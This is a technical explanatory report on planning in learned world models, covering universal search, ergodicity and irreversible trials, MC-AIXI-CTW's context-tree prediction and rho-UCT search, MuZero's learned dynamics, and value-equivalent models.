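# Planning in a learned world model as a substitute for reversible trials

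## What does search by trial need, and what happens when trials cannot be undone?

An artificial agent that plans in a learned world model learns from experience to predict the results of its possible actions, tries out many courses of action within those predictions, and then acts on the one that came out best. MC-AIXI-CTW, a general-purpose learning agent from 2011, works this way, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games. The method is of most interest where a mistake in the world would be permanent, because an attempt inside a prediction uses only computing time and leaves the world unchanged. Whether it can substitute for trial and error depends on what trial and error needs in order to work.

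### Agents, environments and models

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), which introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, describes an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. The agent's only information is the history, the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history. The value of a policy from a given history is the expected total reward from following it for a fixed number of further cycles. Because the environment may respond partly by chance, the expected total is an average over its possible responses, weighted by their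 probabilities.

In this formalism, the environment is a set of probabilities for each observation and reward, given every possible history and next action. The agent does not know these probabilities, but it can estimate them from experience. These estimates are the agent's world model (Veness and colleagues write "environment model"). The model has the same mathematical form as the environment, but usually only approximates it.

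Suppose a robot has to move a glass from a shelf to a table. Its actions are motor commands, its observations are camera images, and it receives a reward of 1 when the glass stands on the table. An attempt with the real arm is a real trial, and the robot cannot undo its effects on the glass. An attempt made only in the world model is a simulated trial, also called a rollout. Planning means choosing an action by comparing simulated trials.

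### Universal search

The cleanest account of search by trial comes from theoretical computer science. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) considers problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. Given an input x, the task is to find a y of comparable length that passes a fast test. Examples are finding a proof of limited length and finding a node-by-node match between two networks. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest additive term. The two-page paper does not show how to construct the algorithm.

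In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) describes a search that runs all programs side by side. A program that is l bits long receives a fraction 2^(−l) of the total computing time, so shorter programs get more time. The search tests each output, because an arbitrary program can output anything, and stops at the first one that passes.

A single processor has to take the programs in turn. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, gives a version that proceeds in rounds:

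1. Set a time budget T, which is one step at the start.
2. Try every program for which 2^(−l) × T steps are enough to run it and test its output, and cut off any program that reaches this limit.
3. If an output passes the test, stop. Otherwise double T and go back to step 2.

The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another, so a round with budget T takes at most T steps. Schmidhuber allows the shares to be any probabilities assigned to programs, whether or not they depend on length, so a designer can build in a hunch about good solutions.

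Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem, and running it and checking its output takes 100 steps. The program gets 1/1,024 of the search's time, so it finishes, and the search ends, once the search has used 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 steps. In general, if the program is l bits long, the search needs at most 2^l times the program's own time, including checking. The version in rounds takes somewhat more steps. When T is 65,536, the program is allowed only 64 of the 100 steps it needs. In the next round, T is 131,072, the allowance is 128 steps, and the program succeeds. All the rounds up to that point take at most 262,143 steps in total.

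Nobody has to know beforehand which program will succeed. The factor of 1,024 also stays the same however large the input becomes, which makes the method optimal in Levin's sense. But the factor doubles with each extra bit of program length. It passes a million at 20 bits, and programs of practical interest are far longer. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that a number as large as 2^500 is finite only in a mathematical sense.

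In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply the same bound to agents built on language models and argue that learning helps by reducing this factor. Experience with related tasks lets a solver encode good programs in fewer bits, for example by reusing parts of earlier solutions. Each bit saved halves the bound on search time.

### What the method relies on

The bound depends on three properties of the trials, which are easy to overlook because ordinary computation supplies them.

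The arithmetic above applies only if every trial starts from the same state. The 10-bit program in the example solves the problem in 100 steps if it starts with a clean memory and the original input. If hundreds of other programs have already altered the memory, it may do something else.

Search by trial requires that failed trials leave no lasting changes. This is hardly an issue on an idealised machine with unlimited storage, but a real computer has to clean up after each program, and Schmidhuber devotes a large part of his paper to this cleanup. Before a program changes a memory cell for the first time, his procedure saves the old value on a stack. When the program runs out of time or hits an error, the procedure restores the saved values. Undoing a trial takes about as long as running it, so the search takes at most twice as long. The search must also be able to interrupt every basic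 instruction at any moment and reverse its partial effects, which is a reasonable requirement for software but not for a mechanical arm halfway through a swing.

Search by trial needs a fast and correct test of success. The search may have to test many outputs before it finds a good one, so Hutter's bound counts checking time as well as running time. An incorrect test does more damage than a slow one, because the search halts at the first output that passes, and if the test accepts some wrong answers, one may well come up before the right answer. Achille and Soatto give examples of tasks that come with a usable test, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker or writing code that must pass given unit tests. They concede that this setting is narrow, and they leave aside the case in which the solver must learn the reward from data.

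### An agent with a single history

An agent acting in the world cannot start every attempt from the same state or discard a failed one, as universal search can. After a failure, the next attempt begins from a longer history that includes it, and in the formalism of Veness and colleagues the environment's responses can depend on that history in any way. If the robot drops the glass on the first attempt, the second attempt is a different problem because the glass is in pieces.

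Schmidhuber describes the same limit in his own method. He designed it for environments that can be reset, and he writes that in others "it loses parts of its theoretical foundation". It can work out movements for a robot arm in a simulation. But its procedure for undoing failed trials requires an exact reset, which may not be guaranteed with a physical robot. Hutter goes further and lists reinforcement learning among the problems that do not fit the form of universal search.

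Even a small risk of damage becomes serious over many trials. Suppose the robot makes 1,024 real trials, one for each string of 10 bits, and each carries an independent 1% chance of permanent damage. The chance of surviving them all is 0.99^1,024, or about 1 in 30,000, and the chance of still being intact falls below one half at the 69th trial. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 1,024, the robot would need a risk per trial of about 1 in 100,000. The total risk in universal search would be higher still, because it would also start many programs longer than 10 bits.

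In a laboratory, a person often supplies the missing reset by putting the glass back on the shelf or setting the robot upright. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes such help in its formal framework. The agent can ask for a human intervention, or the environment can impose one when the agent reaches a detectably irreversible state. Each intervention uses up part of a limited budget, and training ends permanently when the budget runs out. An agent limited in this way cannot reset as often as universal search requires.

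Even this kind of help cannot rescue an agent from a trap, which is a situation, entered by the agent's own action, from which it can no longer reach good outcomes. For example, a robot that has driven down a flight of stairs and broken its only arm is in a trap. An ergodic environment contains no traps, because the agent can always get back to any situation. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an environment ergodic if, from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other. (A Markov decision process is an environment whose next state depends, apart from chance, only on the present state and the action.) *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the word for Markov chains, which are processes that run without anyone choosing actions, and also requires that the chain not get stuck in a repeating cycle.

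*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* points out that in an ergodic environment, a policy that gives every action some chance of being tried will eventually visit every state. Even an unskilled agent can therefore return to its starting point after a failure, although this may take a very long time. A non-ergodic environment can contain irreversible steps without containing traps. For example, a robot that breaks the seal on a box of supplies cannot restore the seal, but it may be no worse off.

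Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that existing algorithms with strong exploration guarantees tend to need this assumption, and that most physical systems violate it because they "would break before any reasonable exploration has taken place". Better search algorithms do not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the machinery and its surroundings.

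### Moving the trials into a model

The remedy this report studies is to run the trials in a world model before taking the real action. Schmidhuber outlines such a system in the same paper. It has two modules, a predictor, which is the world model, and a searcher, which uses the predictor to look for actions. The system runs in cycles and takes one real action in each. At the start of a cycle, the predictor has a fixed amount of time to find a better program for predicting observations and rewards from the history so far. Both modules work entirely inside the computer, where memory can again be saved and restored, so the searcher can drop a simulated glass many times and start each trial with the glass unbroken.

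The idea of testing actions in a model predates the machines that do it. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that the nervous system works by modelling external events. An engineer can design a bridge on paper and predict that it will hold, instead of building several and sending a train over each. Similarly, an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can "try out various alternatives" and react to situations before they arise. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, wrote that scientists try to eliminate their false theories and "let them die in their stead", whereas a believer, animal or human, perishes with false beliefs. Popper meant theories set down in language and open to criticism. Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds*, extended the idea to animals in general. His Skinnerian creatures try out actions in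 the environment and repeat the ones that bring reward, which is fine "as long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". His Popperian creatures first screen their actions in an inner environment, where a bad choice does no harm. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett warned against imagining that such animals build and test models knowingly and on purpose, and he pointed to kinds of creature intermediate between the two types.

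Craik and Dennett both thought a model could be useful without looking like the world. Craik's example is Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but reproduce the rise and fall of the water. Dennett notes that pilots could learn what to do in an emergency from a book, though less effectively than from a flight simulator. He does think the inner environment must contain a good deal of accurate information about the outer one. Without it, screening actions in advance is no better than tossing a coin. Craik thought that even a good model is "bound somewhere to break down" because it differs from the process it imitates. It will either show properties that the real process lacks or lack properties that the real process has. If the robot's world model wrongly predicts that glasses bounce, the robot can test a careless plan a thousand times in simulation and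 find nothing wrong with it.

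## How does MC-AIXI-CTW try out actions in its model and undo them?

MC-AIXI-CTW is a scaled-down version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but it defines what the best action would be without computational limits. Veness and colleagues approximated AIXI's two parts, prediction and planning, with algorithms that run on an ordinary workstation. Planning uses Monte Carlo (MC) methods, which rely on random samples, and prediction uses context tree weighting (CTW).

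### AIXI's action rule

Let a stand for an action, o for an observation and r for a reward, and suppose the agent is in cycle t and plans m cycles ahead. AIXI then chooses

next action = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the agent's actions as input, outputs exactly the observations and rewards of the history so far, followed by those of one possible future. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight. In AIXI, the weight expresses how plausible the program is as a description of the environment, whereas universal search uses the same weights to divide computing time among programs.

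The square brackets hold the total reward in that possible future. The sums and maxima to their left alternate, a pattern called expectimax. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum assumes that the agent will take the best action available at that point, given what it will have observed by then. AIXI considers every program that agrees with the past, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it also chooses well afterwards.

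*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the weighted mixture of possible environments as a "world model" that AIXI uses for planning. It explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

No computer can carry out the rule, because there are infinitely many programs, some of them run forever without producing the required output, and no general procedure can identify which ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that under the standard definition with an unlimited planning horizon, no program can even produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and confirming a tie is harder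 than picking one of the tied actions. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this difficulty. Leike and Hutter define a version whose provisional answers do settle, although nobody running it would know when they had.

Planning would take a lot of computation even with a perfect model. One of the test problems in the 2011 experiments is a four-by-four grid with four actions and two possible responses in each cycle. Looking 12 cycles ahead means considering 8^12 possible futures, or about 69 billion.

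### Predicting with context trees

AIXI's mixture contains every program, while MC-AIXI-CTW uses the much smaller class of prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. Veness and colleagues give an example with three rules. If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1. If the last two bits were 10, the probability is 0.3, and if they were 00, it is 0.5. Each rule is a leaf of the tree, and the bits that select it are its context.

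The agent has to learn both the probabilities at the leaves and the shape of the tree. For the probabilities, it counts what has followed each context. If a zeros and b ones have followed, it estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. The probability it gives that the next bit is 1 starts at 1/2, then becomes 3/4 if the first bit is a 1 or 1/4 if it is a 0. The estimate changes quickly at first but never reaches 0 or 1.

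For the shape, the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, and gives small trees more weight. With D = 2 there are five shapes. The one that ignores context altogether has a weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. At depth 5 there are already 458,330 shapes, and the experiments use depths between 32 and 96. Context tree weighting computes the exact average without listing the shapes. It keeps a single full tree with counts at every node, and calculates a weighted probability for each node from the bottom up:

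- At the lowest level, this is the probability that the estimator gives to the bits recorded there.
- At every other node, it is half the estimator's probability for that node's bits, plus half the product of the weighted probabilities of the two nodes below.

The first half covers shapes that stop at the node, and the second covers shapes that continue to a longer context. The value at the root, the top node, is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root to the lowest level, so the work grows with D rather than the number of shapes.

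Veness and colleagues show how the counts change for the sequence 1001 and a tree of depth two. The first two bits serve only as context. The third bit, a 0, comes after 10, so the agent records a zero at three nodes: the root, the node for contexts ending in 0, and the node for contexts ending in 10. The probability at the root is now 1/2. The fourth bit, a 1, comes after 00. The agent records a one at the root, at the node for contexts ending in 0, and at the node for contexts ending in 00. It then recalculates:

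1. The nodes for 10 and 00 have recorded one bit each, so both have probability 1/2.
2. The node for contexts ending in 0 has recorded a zero and then a one, to which the estimator gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Its weighted probability is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/16.
3. The root has recorded the same two bits. The node for contexts ending in 1 has no data and counts as 1, so the root's weighted probability is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 3/16 = 5/32.

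Dividing the new value at the root by the old one gives 5/16, the probability the model assigned to a 1 before the fourth bit arrived. Shapes that treat 10 and 00 as the same context gave the 1 a probability of 1/4, and shapes that separate them gave it 1/2. Because the second group gave the 1 a higher probability, its share of the total weight rises from 1/4 to 2/5.

Two changes turn context tree weighting into a world model. The agent adds the bits of its own actions to the context but does not update any counts for them, so the model predicts what follows an action but not the action itself. The agent also keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the observation and reward. To simulate one cycle, it draws these bits one at a time from the predicted probabilities.

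### Choosing which action to simulate

For planning, Veness and colleagues use an algorithm they call ρUCT, where ρ stands for the environment model. It estimates the expectimax values by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all. It stores the results in a search tree, which is separate from the context trees. The search tree has decision nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where the model supplies an observation and a reward. Each simulated trial has four phases:

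1. Selection: starting from the present history, the algorithm moves down the existing search tree, choosing actions by the rule below and drawing observations and rewards from the model.
2. Expansion: when the trial leaves the existing tree, the algorithm adds a new node.
3. Simulation: from there it chooses actions at random until the trial contains m actions.
4. Backpropagation: it adds up the rewards and updates the average and the number of visits at each node in the search tree that the trial passed through.

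At a decision node with history h, the algorithm first tries each action once. After that it picks the action a with the highest score:

V(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C × √(log T(h) / T(ha))

V(ha) is the average total reward in earlier trials that took action a at this node. Dividing it by the remaining horizon m and the range of possible rewards, from α to β, puts it on a common scale. T(h) is the number of trials that reached the node, and T(ha) is the number that then took action a. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials, and the constant C sets its size.

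Suppose 100 trials have reached a node. In 90 of them the algorithm took one action, with an average scaled reward of 0.6, and in 10 it took another, with an average of 0.4. If C is 1, the scores are 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the algorithm simulates the second action next, despite its lower average. As that action's trials accumulate, its bonus shrinks, and most simulations return to the action with the higher average. With enough trials, the averages converge to the true expectimax values under the model. The agent can stop at any time and take the action with the highest average so far.

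### Why the model has to change during a trial

The Tiger test problem shows why a simulated trial involves more than reading predictions from a fixed model. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, which carries a 1-point penalty and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the same answer both times, the expected reward is about +6.7.

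Listening brings no reward directly and helps only by changing what the agent expects behind each door, so a simulated trial has to include that change. When the model produces a simulated sound, the agent updates the context trees as if it had heard a real one, and uses the updated trees for the rest of the trial. In *AIXIjs*, a thesis that reimplements ρUCT in a web browser, Aslanides (2017) argues that descriptions of the method give this point too little emphasis. A rational agent that plans under uncertainty should simulate changes in its own beliefs as well as changes in the world.

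### Undoing a simulated trial

A simulated trial updates the context trees from describing a history of t cycles to describing one of t + m cycles. The agent must undo these updates before the next trial begins. Otherwise, it would count its own predictions as evidence, and after thousands of trials they would outweigh the real history.

The agent undoes a trial by running the updates backwards. It works from the last bit of the simulated history to the first. For each observation or reward bit, it removes one count from every node on the path that the bit had changed, then recalculates the probabilities. In the 1001 example, undoing the fourth bit means removing a one from three nodes. The estimator's probability at the root goes from 1/8 back to 1/2, and the weighted probability goes from 5/32 back to 1/2. Veness and colleagues reject two other methods. Saving a full copy of the trees before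 every trial is wasteful because each trial changes only a small part of them, and rebuilding the trees from the real history takes longer as that history grows.

Undoing a simulated trial takes time proportional to the depth of the trees, the number of bits in an observation and reward, and the length of the trial, regardless of how long the agent has been running. On Tiger, the agent had 25,000 cycles of experience and ran 25,000 simulated trials per decision, each up to five cycles long. Rebuilding the trees after every trial would mean processing 625 million cycles of history per decision, whereas running the updates backwards means processing at most 125,000.

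Veness and colleagues mention a second method, copy on write. The agent copies only the nodes that the trial changes, leaves the originals alone, and discards the copies afterwards. Schmidhuber's stack of saved values serves a similar purpose for programs in universal search. Aslanides more simply copies the whole model before each trial and restores it afterwards. His models are small, because he judged that context tree weighting would learn too slowly for a demonstration.

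After each simulated trial, the agent discards the simulated events but keeps the average returns and visit counts in the search tree, which it needs to compare actions. Once it finishes searching, it takes one action in the environment, receives a real observation and reward, and permanently updates the context trees with them. It can also keep the part of the search tree that matches what actually happened and continue from there.

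### The 2011 experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. In each, it first built its model while taking many exploratory actions. They then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. For eight of the problems they report what the agent needed to play optimally or nearly so:

| Problem | Real cycles of experience | Simulated trials per decision | Seconds per decision |
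|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| Four-by-four grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The amount of experience MC-AIXI-CTW needs to learn a problem is separate from the amount of search it needs to choose each action. Kuhn poker required the most experience, but the agent looked only two cycles ahead and needed little search. The two Tiger problems required a hundred times as many simulated trials per decision. Veness and colleagues also tested two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both wherever a comparison was possible.

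The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10^60 underlying states, and nobody knows the best policy. Within 250,000 cycles, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score rose with more experience and with more simulated trials per decision.

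To test whether the search tree helped, Veness and colleagues replaced ρUCT with one-step lookahead. This planner uses the same model and the same number of simulated trials, but it compares only first actions and chooses all later ones at random. On Extended Tiger, the average reward per cycle fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In this task, the agent starts in a chair, can learn where the tiger is only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. Random actions rarely complete these steps in the right order, so the simpler planner's trials give it little evidence that preparation increases reward.

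On most of the other problems the difference was small or absent. The results were 1.28 and 1.25 on the cheese maze, and 1.12 and 1.11 on the ordinary Tiger problem. Veness and colleagues suspect that their problems were too modest, and that having an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The evidence for deep search in these experiments therefore comes mostly from Extended Tiger.

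### The real trials behind the model

The agent's simulated trials were harmless, but it could run them only after many real ones. While learning, it took a random action in cycle t with probability εγ^t, where ε was between 0.9 and 0.9999 and γ was slightly below 1, so almost all its early actions were random. On Tiger, where ε was 0.99 and γ was 0.9999, this gives about 9,000 random actions in the first 25,000 cycles. A random action had a one-in-three chance of opening the tiger's door, so the agent met the tiger about 3,000 times through random actions alone.

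MC-AIXI-CTW could continue after its mistakes in these experiments. When it met the tiger, it lost 100 points and the run went on. If the tiger had killed it, the agent would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving its first ten cycles. The other problems also let the agent continue, since a lost hand of poker leads to another hand and Pac-Man restarts when a ghost catches the player. The experiments show that an agent can learn a useful model from scratch and plan in it, but they do not test whether it can do so where a mistake is permanent.

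In principle, the agent should not need random actions. If information would raise its later rewards enough, the search favors actions that acquire it, as it does with listening. But the search counts this benefit only if it arrives within the planning horizon, which was between 2 and 12 cycles in these experiments. Planning over the agent's whole life would take far too much computation, so Veness and colleagues forced the agent to explore.

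Unlimited computation would not entirely solve the problem. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) note in their survey, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, that even AIXI, which assumes unlimited computation, does not explore enough to guarantee that its behaviour eventually becomes optimal in every environment it considers possible.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

Veness and colleagues prove a result about how accurate the model becomes, which they call Theorem 2. It assumes that a fixed set of prediction suffix trees, no deeper than the agent's own, describes the environment exactly. Take any policy and let the agent follow it for b cycles. In each cycle, compare the value that the model assigns to the policy with its true value, and square the difference. The expected sum of these squared errors is at most

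2 × H³ × R² × (K + L)

H is the planning horizon and R is the largest possible reward in one cycle. K is the number of bits needed to encode the shapes of the true trees, so simple environments are easier to learn. L depends on the number of leaves in those trees and grows only with the logarithm of b.

Because the total error grows so slowly, the average error per cycle tends to zero. Suppose the environment is a single three-leaf tree, like the one described earlier, and the horizon is four cycles. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 cycles, the bound on the total error rises by less than half, so the bound on the average error falls about seventyfold. Doubling the horizon has a much stronger effect, making the bound eight times as large.

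The theorem holds for every policy, but it does not guarantee that the model becomes accurate about all of them at once. The errors in the sum are those along histories that the policy itself produces, so the agent's estimate of a policy's value becomes reliable if the agent follows that policy. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states more generally that an agent of this kind learns the value of its own actions, but not of "counterfactual actions that it does not take".

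If the robot from the earlier example always carries the glass slowly, its model will become accurate about carrying glasses slowly but may remain wrong about throwing them. An error that makes throwing look worse than it is will never be corrected, because the robot will never throw a glass. If the error makes throwing look better than it is, the planner may select a throw, and the robot will discover the mistake in a real trial.

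Leike shows that the first kind of error can persist. He constructs initial weights that make AIXI believe any departure from a chosen policy will very likely lead to zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to that policy as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from it. Its observations cannot correct the belief, because environments with and without this punishment look identical unless it departs from the policy.

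Theorem 3 supports the claim that the agent's average reward can approach the optimum, but only in ergodic environments, where no mistake is permanent.

### Limits and later versions

Veness and colleagues name the restricted class of models as one of the agent's two main limitations, along with the need for forced exploration. The agent does badly if short contexts do not predict the environment well, and learning a large tree takes a prohibitive amount of experience. On Tiger, one cycle takes up 11 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than nine cycles. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

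Later work has tried to widen the class of models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) keeps context tree weighting but runs it on sequences of logical statements about the history instead of raw bits. This lets a designer supply background knowledge about which features of the situation matter.

Kim and Lee (2026) remove the simulated trials in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI-CTW, uses context tree weighting to predict directly the total reward over the next few cycles for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but chooses at random at least 1% of the time. In Kim and Lee's tests, it earned more than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the four-by-four grid.

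The comparison put MC-AIXI-CTW at a disadvantage. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee gave it 40 simulated trials per decision on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500, and stopped all its runs after 10,000 cycles. They acknowledge that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. AIQI-CTW saves that computation because it never simulates the environment, but it cannot try an action without taking it. That matters little in these three games, because a bad action at worst loses a round or wastes a move.

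## How do MuZero and later planners search in a compressed model?

MC-AIXI-CTW predicts observations bit by bit. That works for the 11 bits of a cycle in the Tiger problem, but a single video frame can take hundreds of thousands of bits. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans without predicting observations. It encodes what it has observed as an internal summary and predicts how each action would change that summary. From the summary it computes only the rewards, values and promising actions that a search needs.

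MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching with the actual rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play without being given the rules, and it learned 57 Atari video games with the same method.

### Three learned functions

MuZero's world model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state s⁰, which is a block of numbers.
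- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy prior, a learned guess at which actions are good.

For Atari games, h receives the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them, about 1.2 million numbers, and returns a hidden state of 9,216 numbers. In Go, the hidden state has 92,416 numbers, far more than the 361 points on the board, so the model is simpler only in what it has to predict correctly. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board, and MuZero has no function for converting it back into one.

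### Choosing a move

Before each move, MuZero runs 800 simulated trials in board games and 50 in Atari. As in MC-AIXI-CTW, each trial moves down a search tree by taking the action with the highest score, and adds a new node where it leaves the tree. For each new node, MuZero applies g once to get the reward and the next hidden state, then f once to get that state's value and policy prior.

MuZero stops at the new node and uses the learned value as its estimate of the rewards that would follow, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW would continue with random actions. MuZero then adds this value to the rewards along the path and updates the averages and visit counts on the way back up the tree.

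The score of action a in hidden state s is

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier trials that took the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the policy prior. N(s, a) is the number of trials that took the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions at the node. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the last factor stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size.

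Suppose again that 100 trials have reached a node, where 90 took one action and averaged 0.6, and 10 took another and averaged 0.4. If the prior gives both actions 0.5, the scores are 0.67 and 0.97, and the search tries the second action next. If the prior is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the scores are 0.71 and 0.63, and the search tries the first.

The prior can also keep an action out of the search. An untried action starts with an average of 0. If its prior is 0.001, its score is still below 0.04 after 800 trials, so the search will not simulate it as long as another action scores higher. This saves a lot of computation when the prior is right. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the priors in board games, so the search occasionally tries moves it would otherwise skip.

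After the last trial, MuZero picks its real action using the visit counts at the root of the search tree. In Atari, the probability of an action is proportional to N^(1/T), where N is its visit count. Schrittwieser and colleagues lower T from 1 to 0.25 during training. If one action has 40 visits and the only other has 10, MuZero takes the first with probability 80% at the start of training and 99.6% at the end.

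MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, where it has access to the real game. Deeper in the tree, a simulated trial may include an illegal move or continue after the game has ended. In practice, the network soon learns to give almost no prior probability to moves that never occur in real games, and it is trained to keep predicting the same value once a game is over.

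### Returning to the start

MuZero doesn't have to undo a simulated trial, because the search never changes h, g or f and every node in the tree stores its own hidden state. Each new trial starts from s⁰, which is still in memory. MC-AIXI-CTW had to reverse its updates because its model kept learning during each trial.

That learning also allowed MC-AIXI-CTW to plan a different response to each sound in the Tiger problem. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so its tree would contain only one hidden state after listening, whichever door the sound came from. MuZero could still learn that listening is useful, because it fits its values to real games in which it heard the tiger and acted on the sound. But its search could not find this out by comparing the possible sounds. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to future work and did not address poker or other games with hidden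 information.

### Training the model

MuZero learns from its own play. It stores each game with the observations, actions, rewards and search results, and then trains on short stretches of it:

1. Pick a position from a stored game and apply h to the observations up to that point.
2. Apply g five times, using the five actions that MuZero actually took next.
3. At the start and after each step, compare the predicted reward, value and policy prior with targets from the stored game.
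4. Adjust all three functions together to reduce the differences.

Written as a formula, the quantity to minimize is

Σ(k = 0 to K) [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

with K = 5. The three terms in the brackets measure the errors at step k. The first compares the predicted reward r with the real reward u. The second compares the value v with a target z, which in board games is the final result. In Atari, z is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's own estimate of what follows, with later rewards counting slightly less. The third compares the prior p with π, the share of visits that each action received when MuZero searched from that position. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

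No term in MuZero's training loss compares a prediction with an observation. If the hidden state after a move doesn't record where the piece went, training will correct the omission only if it makes a later prediction of reward, value or policy less accurate.

A search usually finds better moves than the prior alone, so training the prior to match the search results improves the prior and gives the next search a better starting guess. This works even with very little search. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has eight possible actions, MuZero learned to play effectively with only six simulated trials per move.

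MuZero still needed a lot of real play. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames per second. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, by repeating the search on old positions with the latest network.

### Wrong about the world but right for planning

A model that ignores observations can be badly wrong about the world and still lead to good decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Take a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number. From any state, compute the expected reward for one step under π, plus the expected v of the next state multiplied by a discount factor γ:

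T(v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

A Bellman update is the basic step in calculating values. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a careless push is equally likely to leave the robot's glass safely on the table, with a value of 1, or in pieces on the floor, with a value of 0. A second model predicts that the glass always ends up balanced on the table's edge, a state to which v gives 0.5. This never happens in reality, and the model never predicts a broken glass, but its Bellman update matches that of an accurate model because the expected value of the next state is 0.5 in both. A planner could therefore use the second model to compare the push correctly with other actions.

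The two models agree only for functions that assign 0.5 to the edge, so they disagree if another function in the set assigns it 0.9. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only a perfect model of the environment is left.

A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) proposed a weaker requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence*. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it assigns each policy its true value, which is the total discounted reward the policy would earn in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy. For example, if the color of the kitchen curtains doesn't affect reward, a model may have it change at random.

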